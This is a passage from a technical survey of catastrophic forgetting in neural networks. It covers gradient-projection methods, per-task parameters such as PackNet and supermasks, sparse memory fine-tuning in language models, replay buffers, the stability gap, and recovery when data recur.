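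Sutton's 1986 example, in which three hidden units feed an output through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, is a small case of this. The third unit's incoming weights receive the largest gradient whatever the new task is, and the old answers are most sensitive to those same weights. Both effects come from the outgoing weight of 10.

For deep linear networks, Peng, Zhang and colleagues prove that α at the first step is at least about

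L × m / (2r)

where L is the number of layers, m is their width and r is a measure of rank that counts how many directions carry most of the signal. Four layers of width 784 with r = 10 give about 157. With one layer, r equals m, so the bound is only ½ and implies no alignment. In their experiments, too, the alignment depended on the rank only from two layers upwards. Results about linear regression therefore miss this cause of forgetting, since a linear regression model has no other layers to filter the gradient.

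The proof assumes weight decay, training to convergence on the old task, and a new task made by randomly rotating the old inputs. It covers only the first step, and the non-linear case remains open.

*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later supported the idea with a different measurement, examining the new task's gradient before the first update in a simple network, an image network and the language model GPT-2. The parts of the gradient that involve the strongest directions of the inherited weight matrices had 2.2 to 8.9 times the average energy. This happened in every hidden matrix of the first two networks and in 71 of the 72 in GPT-2. These are directions of the weights, not of the curvature, but *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the two sets of directions overlap strongly in pretrained language models.

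### Projecting on both sides of a layer

Ordinary projection methods reduced α from about 1,000 to about 100. They remove directions on the input side of each layer, but the layers above also filter the gradient. In the first layer, whose inputs are the raw data, most of the alignment comes from the layers above. Peng, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second projection, backGP. They record the old task's gradients at each layer's outputs and remove the part of the update along the main directions of those gradients.

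They added backGP to gradient projection memory and two related methods, Adam-NSCL and SGP, and tested them on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with a separate output layer for each task. They also used a spectral penalty, which keeps the weight matrices from losing rank and makes new tasks easier to learn. The table gives final accuracy, with average forgetting in points in brackets.

| Base method | Alone | With spectral penalty | With spectral penalty and backGP |
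|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection memory | 70.0% (18.1) | 77.6% (14.9) | 89.8% (0.4) |
| Adam-NSCL | 76.0% (14.0) | 82.9% (10.7) | 90.3% (0.9) |
| SGP | 77.9% (10.5) | 86.6% (5.9) | 91.4% (1.2) |

BackGP lowered α further without making the updates shorter or the old loss flatter, which is good evidence that the alignment causes much of the forgetting. It reduced accuracy on newly learned tasks by about two points with the first two methods, but not with SGP. After the first task, Peng, Zhang and colleagues also froze one linear layer in each block and every parameter that the projections do not cover, because the base methods still forgot catastrophically without this freezing.

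The base methods forget far more here than in their original papers because a newer type of network learns each task much better and so has more accuracy to lose. On ten tasks, gradient projection memory reached 86.8% accuracy just after learning each task and ended at 76.8%, whereas the older network of Saha and colleagues ended at 72.5% and forgot nothing.

### One constraint per old example

Layer-by-layer projection rules out more updates than it needs to in order to protect old tasks. *Past, Future, All at Once* (Zheng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) counts the constraints. Keeping a layer's output fixed requires every row of the update, one for each output unit, to be perpendicular to every stored input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, 100 stored input directions give 409,600 equations. Each word in a text adds another input, so a few hundred texts can fill all 4,096 dimensions,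 and then the only update that satisfies the equations is zero.

Keeping the loss on one old example unchanged to first order takes a single equation:

(gradient of the loss on that example) · d = 0

With 256 old examples, there are 256 equations for a layer of 16.8 million weights. Orthogonal gradient descent also has one constraint per stored example, but it uses output gradients and keeps them fixed after the old task ends. JANUS, the method of Zheng, Tao and colleagues, uses loss gradients and recomputes them as the weights move. It applies the equation in each layer separately, which is slightly stricter than necessary because the effects of different layers could cancel.

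JANUS runs after fine-tuning and removes the part of the total weight change that violates the equations. Since the gradients are accurate only near the starting point, it moves part of the way, recomputes them from the old examples and projects the remaining change again. It shortens a step if the gradients would change direction too much.

Fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-2-7b on mathematics cut its scores on two tests of general knowledge, TriviaQA and NQ open, to 79% and 18% of their original values. JANUS brought them back to 90% and 85%, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell only from 51.7% to 51.2%. A single projection without recomputing recovered clearly less. Because the equation covers only the first-order effect, an example that the model already fits perfectly gives no protection, since its gradient is zero. Unlike gradient projection memory, JANUS also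 needs old examples.

### Running out of room

Each new task adds restrictions. In EWC, the penalties for successive tasks add up, so the resistance to changing each weight can only grow. In gradient projection memory, the stored directions accumulate until none are left for new tasks. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and each task needs 50 new directions, gradient descent can no longer change the layer after 20 tasks. The number of bits in the weights would allow far more tasks, but the method blocks a direction for all output units even if the old task needs it for only one.

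Tasks that share directions use up less of the space. Saha and colleagues trained a network on five unrelated image datasets in sequence and found 78% of the space already blocked by the end. They acknowledge that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of such tasks this way.

New tasks become harder to learn before the space is full. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*, compared gradient projection memory with two methods that replay old data. Gradient projection memory preserved old tasks best but learned new ones less well, which they attribute to the lack of remaining room. Their remedy gives each stored direction an importance between 0 and 1, which falls when the old and new gradients agree along that direction, so the new task may use it again. This requires storing old examples.

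A large pretrained model may have enough room to keep learning new tasks for a long time. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports about 314 free directions in the fullest layer after ten varied tasks, and free space hardly changed over a sequence of 50 closely related steps. A direction counts as free if the existing weights make little use of it. Old tasks may still use it, so updates there can slightly change old answers.

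## Separate or sparse parameters for each task

Projection methods keep new updates out of the directions that old tasks use. A stricter method is to leave the parameters that old tasks use unchanged. If the output on task A does not depend on a parameter, changing that parameter by any amount leaves the output the same. This protection is exact even in a deep non-linear network, where orthogonal gradient descent protects old outputs only approximately. French tried something similar with sharpening in 1991, but it reduced the sharing between items without eliminating it.

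Freezing A's parameters is not quite enough, because new weights that send signals into a unit A uses can still change the answers on A. A design has to freeze the old parameters and keep the new ones out of A's computation. Researchers published three well-known ways of doing this between 2016 and 2020.

### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a new network, which they call a column, for every task:

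1. Train column 1 on the first task until it converges, then freeze its weights.
2. For the second task, add column 2 with random starting weights. Each of its layers reads the layer below in its own column and, through extra "lateral" weights, the layer below in column 1.
3. Train only column 2 and its lateral weights, then freeze them too. Column 3 will read from both.

Signals pass only from old columns to new ones, so column 1 computes exactly what it did before, and no later task can cause forgetting. Saving a copy of the network after every task would also prevent forgetting, but the lateral weights let a new task reuse old features.

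Rusu and colleagues measured the reuse by training game-playing networks and comparing their average score during training with that of a single network trained only on the new game, whose average counts as 100%. The table gives the mean, with the median in brackets.

| Method | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole old network | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
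| New column beside a frozen random one | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| New column beside a trained one | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |

On Atari, the new column did about as well as fine-tuning, which destroys the old skill. The mean of 491% on mazes must come from a few games, since the median is 115%. On the Pong variants, an old column with random weights also helped, so not all of the gain there comes from what the old column had learned.

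The network grows with every task. With plain lateral weights, the tenth column would need about ten times as many weights as the first, so Rusu and colleagues pass the activities of earlier columns through a small intermediate layer. They also found that each new column used only part of its capacity, and that this part shrank as columns were added. *NORACL* (2026) describes a method that reduces this waste by adding units only where a new task needs them. The network grew mostly in its first layer on digits with shuffled pixels, because each shuffle needs new low-level features, and mostly in its second layer when the tasks were different pairs of ordinary digits.

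A progressive network needs a task label at test time, because something has to choose the column.

### Packing tasks into one network

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) keeps the network's size fixed and frees some of its weights after each task. It starts with a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In every layer, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights by magnitude to zero, retrains the rest briefly to recover the lost accuracy, and freezes them. The next task trains the freed weights and can also use the frozen ones. The method repeats these steps after each new task, pruning only the weights trained for that task.

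For example, in the two-weight model, let task A be the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, and task B the same input with the answer 3. No single setting of the weights solves both. Training on A from zero gives (0.5, 0.5). Pruning w₂ and retraining gives (1, 0), and w₁ is then frozen. Training on B raises w₂ to 2, so the output is 3. To answer A, the network switches w₂ off, and the output is 1.

The network therefore has to store a mask that records which weights each task uses. Each task uses its own weights and those of all earlier tasks, so the mask only needs to record which task introduced each weight. With four tasks, that takes 2 bits per weight, a sixteenth of the size of a 32-bit weight.

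Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks to VGG-16, an image network: recognising bird species, car models and kinds of flowers. The table gives the error rates when they pruned 75% of the weights at each stage.

| Task | New output layer only | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 39.2% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
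| Cars | 56.4% | 23.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

PackNet took 595 MB, while the four separate networks took 2,173 MB. Pruning causes the 2.5-point loss on ImageNet before training on any new task begins, and the ImageNet error cannot change after that.

Each new task leaves fewer free weights for the next. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights in the layers that the method prunes. If the first round frees half of them and each later round frees about three quarters of the weights it trained, the second task can train 67 million, the third about 50 million and the fourth about 37 million. At this rate, about 4 million free weights would remain after ten added tasks. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task added, 18.3% when they were the second and 19.9% when they were the third.

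PackNet also needs a task label. It cannot produce outputs for all its tasks in one pass, because each task's mask changes the activations inside the network. Pruning whole filters (groups of weights that act together) would make a single pass possible, but Mallya and Lazebnik could prune only about 30% of the filters this way, which left room for just one new task.

### Masks over random weights

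Unlike *PackNet*, *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) never trains the weights. Every weight keeps its random starting value, which is c or −c for some constant c in each layer. For each task the method learns a "supermask", a choice of which connections to keep. It gives every connection a score, keeps those with high scores and improves the scores by gradient descent. This works because a large random network contains an enormous number of smaller networks, some of which happen to do the task well.

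The network's random weights never change and the masks for old tasks stay in storage, so with the right mask, forgetting is exactly zero. The store of masks grows as tasks are added, but the weights need not be stored because the computer can regenerate them from a random seed. Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes and gave the network the task label. It reached 89.6% accuracy with 195 MB of storage, or 86.4% with 66 MB. A hundred separately trained networks reached 92.6% but took 10,223 MB.

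Their method can also infer which task an image comes from. It overlays all k masks, each with weight 1/k, and measures how uncertain the network's answer is. It then picks the mask whose weight, if increased, would reduce that uncertainty fastest. This takes one gradient computation on a single image. The network learned 2,500 different shuffles of the digit images in this way. After 250 shuffles it had 94.9% accuracy, while a version of elastic weight consolidation had 33.9% after only ten.

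A wrongly guessed mask gives a wrong answer even though the right one is still stored. Wortsman and colleagues report that inferring the mask fails on harder and less uniform problems, where a network can give very confident outputs with the wrong mask. The guarantee of zero forgetting therefore applies only to the stored solutions, and the accuracy a user sees also depends on choosing the right one.

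### Is this still minimising one loss?

These methods use ordinary gradient descent on the current task's loss, so the gradient still contains no term for task A. They drop the assumption that both tasks use the same parameters, which is the third of the four steps in the first section's argument that forgetting is inherent.

With supermasks, one can even write a single loss for all the tasks:

total loss = (loss on task 1 with mask 1) + (loss on task 2 with mask 2) + …

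Each term of the total loss depends on a different mask and on weights that never change. The gradient of the total loss with respect to mask 2 is therefore the same as the gradient of task 2's loss alone, so training on the tasks one after another has the same effect as training on all of them together. This makes supermasks close to the case that Ibias exempts, a collection of networks with one task each.

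Progressive networks and PackNet are a little different, because the new task uses the old weights. Its loss might fall further if the old weights could change, but these methods keep them fixed. Training therefore minimises the total loss one block of weights at a time and never returns to an earlier block. The result need not be much worse than joint training. When Mallya and Lazebnik added a large set of photographs of places to ImageNet, their pruned network had errors of 29.3% on ImageNet and 47.4% on places, compared with 33.5% and 46.0% for a network trained jointly on both.

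Still, the designer, not the loss, supplies the rules for when to freeze a weight, start a new mask or treat the next example as a new task. The masks are also a form of memory. These methods are therefore not plain gradient descent as defined in the first section.

### A few memory slots in a language model

Language models rarely receive their data as a list of labelled tasks. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) use an architecture in which each input already involves only a few parameters. In one layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replace the usual dense computation with a lookup in a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot has a trained key and a trained value. The model compares each token (a word or part of one) with the keys, takes the 32 best matches in each of several parallel lookups, and adds up their values.

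Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots with the highest value of

(share of this batch's lookups that hit the slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of background batches, taken from ordinary pretraining text, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. They use 1,000 background batches. A slot that appears in 999 of them gets a logarithm of about 0.001, and a slot that appears in 9 gets about 4.6. If the new fact uses both equally, the second scores about 4,600 times higher.

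In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with several paraphrases of each, and updated 500 slots per step. Lin and colleagues compared this with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains a small low-rank matrix added to each weight matrix. They measured forgetting by the drop in F1 on a separate question set, NaturalQuestions. F1 scores how well the words of an answer match the correct answer. It fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning also learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

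The optimiser explains part of the gap. Lin and colleagues trained their sparse method with plain SGD, but trained full fine-tuning and LoRA with AdamW, which adapts the step size of each weight. When full fine-tuning and LoRA used SGD instead, they forgot less but learned fewer of the new facts. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less than the other two.

This method does not guarantee zero forgetting, because old text can still use the updated slots, though rarely. Updating more slots, or using larger steps, increased both learning and forgetting. The method needs no task label, because the keys select the slots, but a question with unseen wording must still select some of the slots that the training sentences changed. For a typical fact, the question and all the paraphrases shared 100 to 500 slots. In three examples that Lin and colleagues examined, updating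 25 to 100 slots was enough for a correct answer.

The tests cover facts, which looking up documents already handles well, and Lin and colleagues want to see the method tried on skills such as coding. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that memory layers can be added to an existing model. They replaced three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with memory layers and retrained the new parts on general instructions to repair the damage. The model then learned new facts with little forgetting. They also tried another rule for choosing slots. With it, the model forgot slightly more than with the original rule on one set of questions but did better on another, so the best rule seems to depend on the data.

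### Columns and experts

Many large language models already use different parameters for different tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. But every token still passes through the same attention weights, which determine how information moves between tokens. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) extends the routing to attention. Its model, NESTOR, has eight columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. One router chooses the columns for a token, and a router inside each column chooses the experts. A token uses three columns in the first block of layers, and the number rises with depth to all eight in the last block. Within a column, a token can attend only to tokens that the router sent there.

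A mixture-of-experts model needed 1.13 to 1.29 times as much computation as NESTOR to reach the same pretraining loss. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, needed 3.1 to 4.1 times as much as NESTOR.

Chu and colleagues then trained each model on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German, with no old data, and froze the routers of the two sparse models. On average, all three models improved about equally on the new material, but the loss on the original corpus rose by 0.254 in NESTOR, 0.261 in the mixture of experts and 0.316 in the dense model. So most of the reduction in forgetting came from using experts. Nesting them in columns made the rise only about 3% smaller than in the mixture of experts. They ran each setting only once.

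Their theory predicts a much larger difference. In a simplified one-layer model, every example has a coarse label, say "code" or "mathematics", and a fine label within it. New training data come from a single coarse label. In the nested version, each coarse label has its own column, so the columns for all other labels receive no gradient, and forgetting on those labels is zero. In the version that resembles a mixture of experts, the experts for other labels also stay fixed, but all labels share a matrix called the value map, which transforms the content of every token before any expert processes it. All forgetting on other coarse labels comes from changes to this matrix. Early in training, this forgetting grows with the square of the training time and with the overlap between the directions that the old and new labels use. Chu and colleagues point out that freezing the matrix would remove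 this forgetting without limiting what the simplified model can represent.

The proof gives both versions the correct labels, but in the real model a router has to learn its own division, and it did not learn to separate kinds of text. Identifying which of the five corpora a token came from takes 2.32 bits of information, and the choice of column provided only 0.05 of them. The choice of expert inside a column provided 0.28, about the same as in the ordinary mixture of experts. New German text therefore trains most of the same columns as the old English text. The choice of column does matter, since giving each token another token's columns raised the loss by 0.4 or more, but the router divides tokens by something other than subject or language.

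### Do modules form unaided?

Designers would not need to build in separate parameters for each function if gradient descent separated functions by itself. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether ordinary training produces this separation. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one function.

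A network that had learned both to add and to multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, mostly in its hidden layers, and shared more weights near the input and output. Csordás and colleagues doubt that this is enough separation to prevent forgetting. Another network had to do the same addition on two separate pairs of numbers. Ideally it would have used the same weights for both pairs, but it learned addition twice. The weights for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% (chance) on the other. Removing them left 94% accuracy on the second pair. Sharing depended on where the inputs and outputs were attached, and hardly on how similar the functions were.

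Pressure towards fewer connections seems to help networks divide into separate groups of units. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measured how well small image networks divide into groups with few connections between them. After training with a final phase of pruning, the networks were often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same number of connections and distribution of weights. But this measures how units are connected, and a group of connected units need not correspond to a task.

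Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. A modular solution, with a separate channel for each input, exists. But gradient descent found solutions that mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, which are far more numerous. Neither weight decay nor random noise of a fixed size added to the units changed this. The network formed four separate channels when the noise grew with a unit's activity, or when training penalised the product of a unit's activity and its squared outgoing weights. It also needed a lot of data, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of independent parts.

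Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network on five arithmetic rules at once and scored how far each weight's influence was concentrated on a single rule. In the deepest hidden layer, adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero, raised the score from 0.28 to 0.88. The usual penalty on squared weights worked much less well. The first layer remained shared even under a strong penalty, so training on a new rule could still disturb the old ones there.

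In the experiments with separate functions, the network trained on all of them together, so a division into modules that worked for all of them could lower its loss. A network that trains on A and then only on B gets no such signal. The evidence suggests that gradient descent can find modules when the data are mixed and training rewards sparsity, but there is little reason to expect them when the network learns tasks strictly in sequence.

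### The price of separation

Separate parameters prevent a new task from improving performance on old tasks as well as from harming it. In a progressive network, an old column stays fixed even when training on a later task could have improved it. PackNet also freezes the weights used for old tasks, which leaves later tasks fewer weights to train. Supermasks transfer nothing between tasks through the weights, though Wortsman and colleagues got better results by starting each new mask from the average of the old ones.

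The useful amount of separation depends on the tasks and the training. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of 50 units with a pair of 25-unit modules, one per task, that share an output layer. Each network learned task A, then B, then A again. With large starting weights, which make training lazy, the two designs performed about equally well. With small starting weights, which make training rich, the modules represented similar tasks in overlapping ways and dissimilar tasks in separate ones, while the single network did not. Korte and colleagues conclude that tasks should share as much as their similarity allows, because complete separation risks removing transfer between tasks as well as interference.

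That conclusion requires knowing how similar the tasks are, and the modular network in their experiment was given each task's identity to route its inputs. A system without task labels has to infer both the similarity and the identity from the data, and it will sometimes be wrong.

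## Training with old data kept or returning

The simplest way to give the loss a term for task A is to keep some of A's data and continue training on it. This removes the second of the four steps in the first section's argument that forgetting is inherent, namely that the gradient has no term for task A. The network uses the same weights for every task, so it needs no task label to choose between modules.

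### Replay with a small buffer

The usual method, experience replay, stores a small sample of old examples in a buffer. In the version used by De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, each training step draws a batch of new examples and an equally large batch from the buffer, and follows the gradient of

α × (loss on the new batch) + (1 − α) × (loss on the buffer batch)

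where α is between 0 and 1. A step therefore costs about twice as much as in plain training, however many old tasks the buffer covers. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, set α to 1/n during the nth task, so that all tasks count equally. During the fifth task, for example, the new data make up a fifth of the loss.

Replaying stored examples from earlier tasks helps a lot. De Lange and colleagues split MiniImagenet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes, and tested the network on all the classes without a task label. Plain SGD ended at 3.3% accuracy, no better than a network that knew only the last five classes. With a replay buffer of 10,000 images, a fifth of the training data, the network reached 32.9%.

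Hess and colleagues compared keeping a buffer of 100 images per class with storing all the old data. Their networks trained for only about five to ten passes per task, so the accuracies are all low.

| Tasks | Share of old data in the buffer | Final accuracy with the buffer | Final accuracy with all old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 0, 80 and 160 degrees | about 1/60 | 91.9% | 97.5% |
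| CIFAR-100, same 20 categories in each task | 1/5 | 48.6% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ten new classes in each task | 1/5 | 22.8% | 32.2% |
| MiniImagenet, five new classes in each task | 1/5 | 16.9% | 28.1% |

Keeping the same share of the data helps much less when each task brings new classes. The network then has to tell new classes from old ones, and the buffer holds its only examples of the old ones.

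### A drop that ordinary tests miss

Researchers usually test a network after it finishes each task. De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every training step, on 1,000 held-out examples from each task. When a new task began, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply within a few steps and then partly recovered. They called this the stability gap.

On the five pairs of handwritten digits, the lowest accuracy on each old task averaged 73.0%. Testing every hundred steps instead of every step would have given an average of 91.3%. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, accuracy on every old task fell to 0% at some point. On MiniImagenet, the lowest accuracies averaged 0.5%, although the network's final accuracy was 32.9%.

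The gap also grows as the tasks become less alike. With three tasks made from rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points, but it lowered the average low point from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the gradients. When a new task begins, the network already fits the examples in the buffer, so their gradient is close to zero and the first steps are almost plain gradient descent on the new task. The buffer's gradient grows only once the network's answers on those examples get worse, and then it pulls the weights back. Replay therefore preserves performance on old tasks at least partly by making the network relearn them.

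The same reasoning applies to elastic weight consolidation, whose penalty has zero gradient until the weights move, and to Learning without Forgetting, because the network's outputs match its old ones exactly at the first step. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with both. The gap was larger with GEM, which uses stored examples to correct any step that would raise the loss on an old task, than with replay. Their explanation does not fully account for that result. Networks with frozen parameters for each task cannot have a stability gap, since their outputs on old tasks never change.

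A larger buffer does not remove the gap. On the digit pairs, De Lange and colleagues tried buffers of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples and one that kept everything. Recovery was weaker with smaller buffers. Keeping everything made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

### The gap with all the old data present

Hess and colleagues found that training on all of the old data did not close the gap, which suggests that the gap does not come from replay representing the old data poorly. With all the old data in the loss, the average minimum accuracies on the four benchmarks in the table were 86.7%, 42.9%, 22.5% and 16.5%, about 9 to 12 percentage points below the final accuracy. The comparison is rough because the final accuracy also includes the newest task.

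They concluded that the problem lies in how training minimises the loss, not in the loss itself. The 45-degree example from linear regression shows how this can happen. Task 1 needs w₁ = 0, task 2 needs w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the weights start at (0, 0). If training minimises the sum of both losses in very small steps, task 1's gradient is zero at first, so both weights start rising at the same rate, as they would in training on task 2 alone. The first weight climbs to about 0.20, which gives a loss of 0.04 on task 1, then falls back to zero as the weights approach the joint solution, (0, 1). A straight line from (0, 0) to (0, 1) would have kept the loss on task 1 at zero throughout.

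Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, found such a straight path in real networks. They also removed any difference between the tasks by training an image network on a random half of CIFAR-10, typically for 100 passes, and then continuing on the whole training set. Test accuracy fell from 89% to 74% before recovering. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 65% to 38%, and the network took roughly 3,500 to 4,500 steps to get consistently back above its earlier level. When they dropped the old half of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 20%.

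The loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights before the new data arrived and the final weights, but SGD passed through a region of high loss. Each early step improved the network's accuracy on the batch used for that step, while accuracy on the test images fell. Kamath and colleagues offer no new explanation. Perhaps the unseen images dominated the gradient, much as a new task does, because the network had learned the first half of the data almost perfectly.

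### Changing the steps after a switch

Hess and colleagues tried to improve the path by combining the joint loss with GEM's correction. In the 45-degree example, this would stop w₁ from rising after the first tiny step. In their networks it helped only on the rotated digits, where it raised final accuracy with a buffer from 91.9% to 93.7% and the low point from 83.1% to 84.1%. On CIFAR-100 with the same categories in each task, it cut final accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9%. A version that needed less computation, with a single constraint for all the old tasks, changed almost nothing. Their argument about the path is sound, but these experiments did not produce a fix.

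The gap depends on the training settings. Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap when they kept the same loss but passed through the photographs only once per task, with a smaller step size. De Lange and colleagues did see one in single-pass training on CIFAR-10.

Several other proposals target the first steps on new data:

- The method in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) greatly reduced the gap when a network trained on ImageNet went on to learn photographs of places. It needed 16.7 times fewer updates than joint training.
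- *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) briefly raises the gain of the network's units, meaning how strongly they respond, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the network is. The gap shrank but final accuracy did not improve.
- *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) phases new examples in, so that their weight in the loss rises steadily from zero over a set number of steps. This substantially reduced the drop compared with an abrupt switch.
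- *STABLE* (2026) is an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly just after a task change. Replacing the common optimiser Adam with it made simple fine-tuning competitive with methods designed specifically for continual learning.

The 45-degree example suggests why phasing in a new task helps. If task 2 counts a tenth as much, the peak loss on task 1 drops from 0.04 to about 0.002, because task 1's gradient has time to correct each small disturbance, but training takes longer.

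A smaller gap is useful if people rely on the network while it is still learning. It is less clear whether it also improves final accuracy. The result with STABLE suggests that it can, but the result with dynamic gain does not. The gap also appears outside image classification. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found it in agents that learn from rewards, and *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding in the continued pretraining of language models.

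### Classes that come back

Old data can also return without anyone storing them, as when a robot keeps meeting the same objects in a building. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) studied this with very long sequences of tasks, each containing a few classes drawn at random from a dataset. The network trains on those classes alone, and the researchers then test it on all the classes. With two classes per task, a given class returns every five tasks on average in CIFAR-10 and every 50 in CIFAR-100, where a given pair returns only once every 4,950 tasks on average.

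Their main method is SGD without momentum, with one change to the output layer. Ordinary training on cats and dogs, for example, also lowers the scores of all the absent classes, so they leave those classes out of the loss. This uses only the current labels and stores nothing.

At first the networks forgot as the usual account of catastrophic forgetting predicts, and overall accuracy depended only on the latest task. Over hundreds of tasks, however, accuracy on the full set of handwritten digits rose until it matched that of ordinary mixed training. This happened with most of the optimisers tested, including Adam and SGD with momentum, though these were more sensitive to the step size. Accuracy also rose over 500 to 1,000 tasks on five other image datasets.

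Accuracy depends heavily on how often a class returns. One test used 1,000 tasks of ten classes each, drawn from CIFAR-100, and some classes appeared far more often than others. The table gives accuracy over the last 100 tasks.

| How often a class returned | Narrowest network | Network 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1 to 10 tasks | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| Every 10 to 100 tasks | 15.4% | 32.0% |
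| Every 100 to 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The common classes did well, given that mixed training reached only about 40% on CIFAR-100 in their setup. The rarest classes in the table came up only one to ten times in the whole sequence, and the networks could hardly classify them at the end. The bounds for linear regression allow this, since the average loss can be tiny while a rare task is forgotten. Width helped most for classes that came up moderately often. These networks trained for only one pass per task, and Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that width helps when training is short.

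More training on each task improved the final result up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned. Lesort and colleagues also used the frequencies to reduce the computation needed for replay, by replaying only classes that return every 10 to 100 tasks. This added 21% to the training computation, while replaying every class seen so far would have added 873%. The selective replay did better than random replay with the same amount of computation, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

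In a separate test, the network returned repeatedly to one task, which used five CIFAR-100 classes. The tasks in between used other classes with scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the repeated task collapsed between visits, even when the network returned to it every five tasks. But accuracy after a single pass of retraining fell only slowly while the task was absent, and it tended to rise with each return. Hetherington and Seidenberg found the same kind of saving in relearning in 1989.

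### Recovery before a document returns

A language model can even recover its performance on old data before seeing them again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open language models from the Pythia family on news articles in a fixed cycle. In the main experiment, a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 articles one at a time, taking ten steps of gradient descent on each. It went through the articles five times in the same randomly chosen order.

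In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose as the model trained on others, as expected. But it peaked at around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The other articles followed the same pattern. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order in every cycle, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article returned.

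Recovery is the share of the forgetting that is reversed before an article returns. If the loss is 1 just after training on an article, climbs to 3 and is back down to 2 just before the article returns, the recovery is 50%. Recovery increased sharply between the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters and was stronger still in larger ones. Models that started from random weights also recovered, but less strongly. Taking more training steps on each article increased recovery, and freezing the model's early layers reduced it. Recovery still occurred with 200 articles in the cycle, and it also occurred in image models.

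As a result, the model was better prepared for the next article. From the second cycle on, the average loss on each article just before training on it was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with a shuffled one. The fixed order also gave a lower loss at three other model sizes. This loss measures readiness for the next article, not performance on all the articles at once, so the result does not conflict with the finding that random orders often work better for linear regression.

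Training on an article helped the model nearly as much on the article before it as on the one after it. This suggests that neighbours in the cycle come to have similar representations, rather than that the model learns to predict which article comes next. Yang and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model. Slowly changing weights assign each article a point, and a fast-changing vector w jumps to the current article's point. In the simplest version, the loss is half the squared distance between w and that point. When training moves on, the next article's point shifts a little towards w, which is still at the previous article's point. Neighbours therefore draw together, and since the first article follows the last, the points settle into a ring. As w travels round the ring, it approaches the first article's point before training returns to that article.

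The toy model does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models, and the researchers ran most of their variations in only one setting. A model trained with plain gradient descent still forgets each article for much of the cycle, and the recovery depends on showing the articles in a fixed order.

### Forgetting when nothing changes

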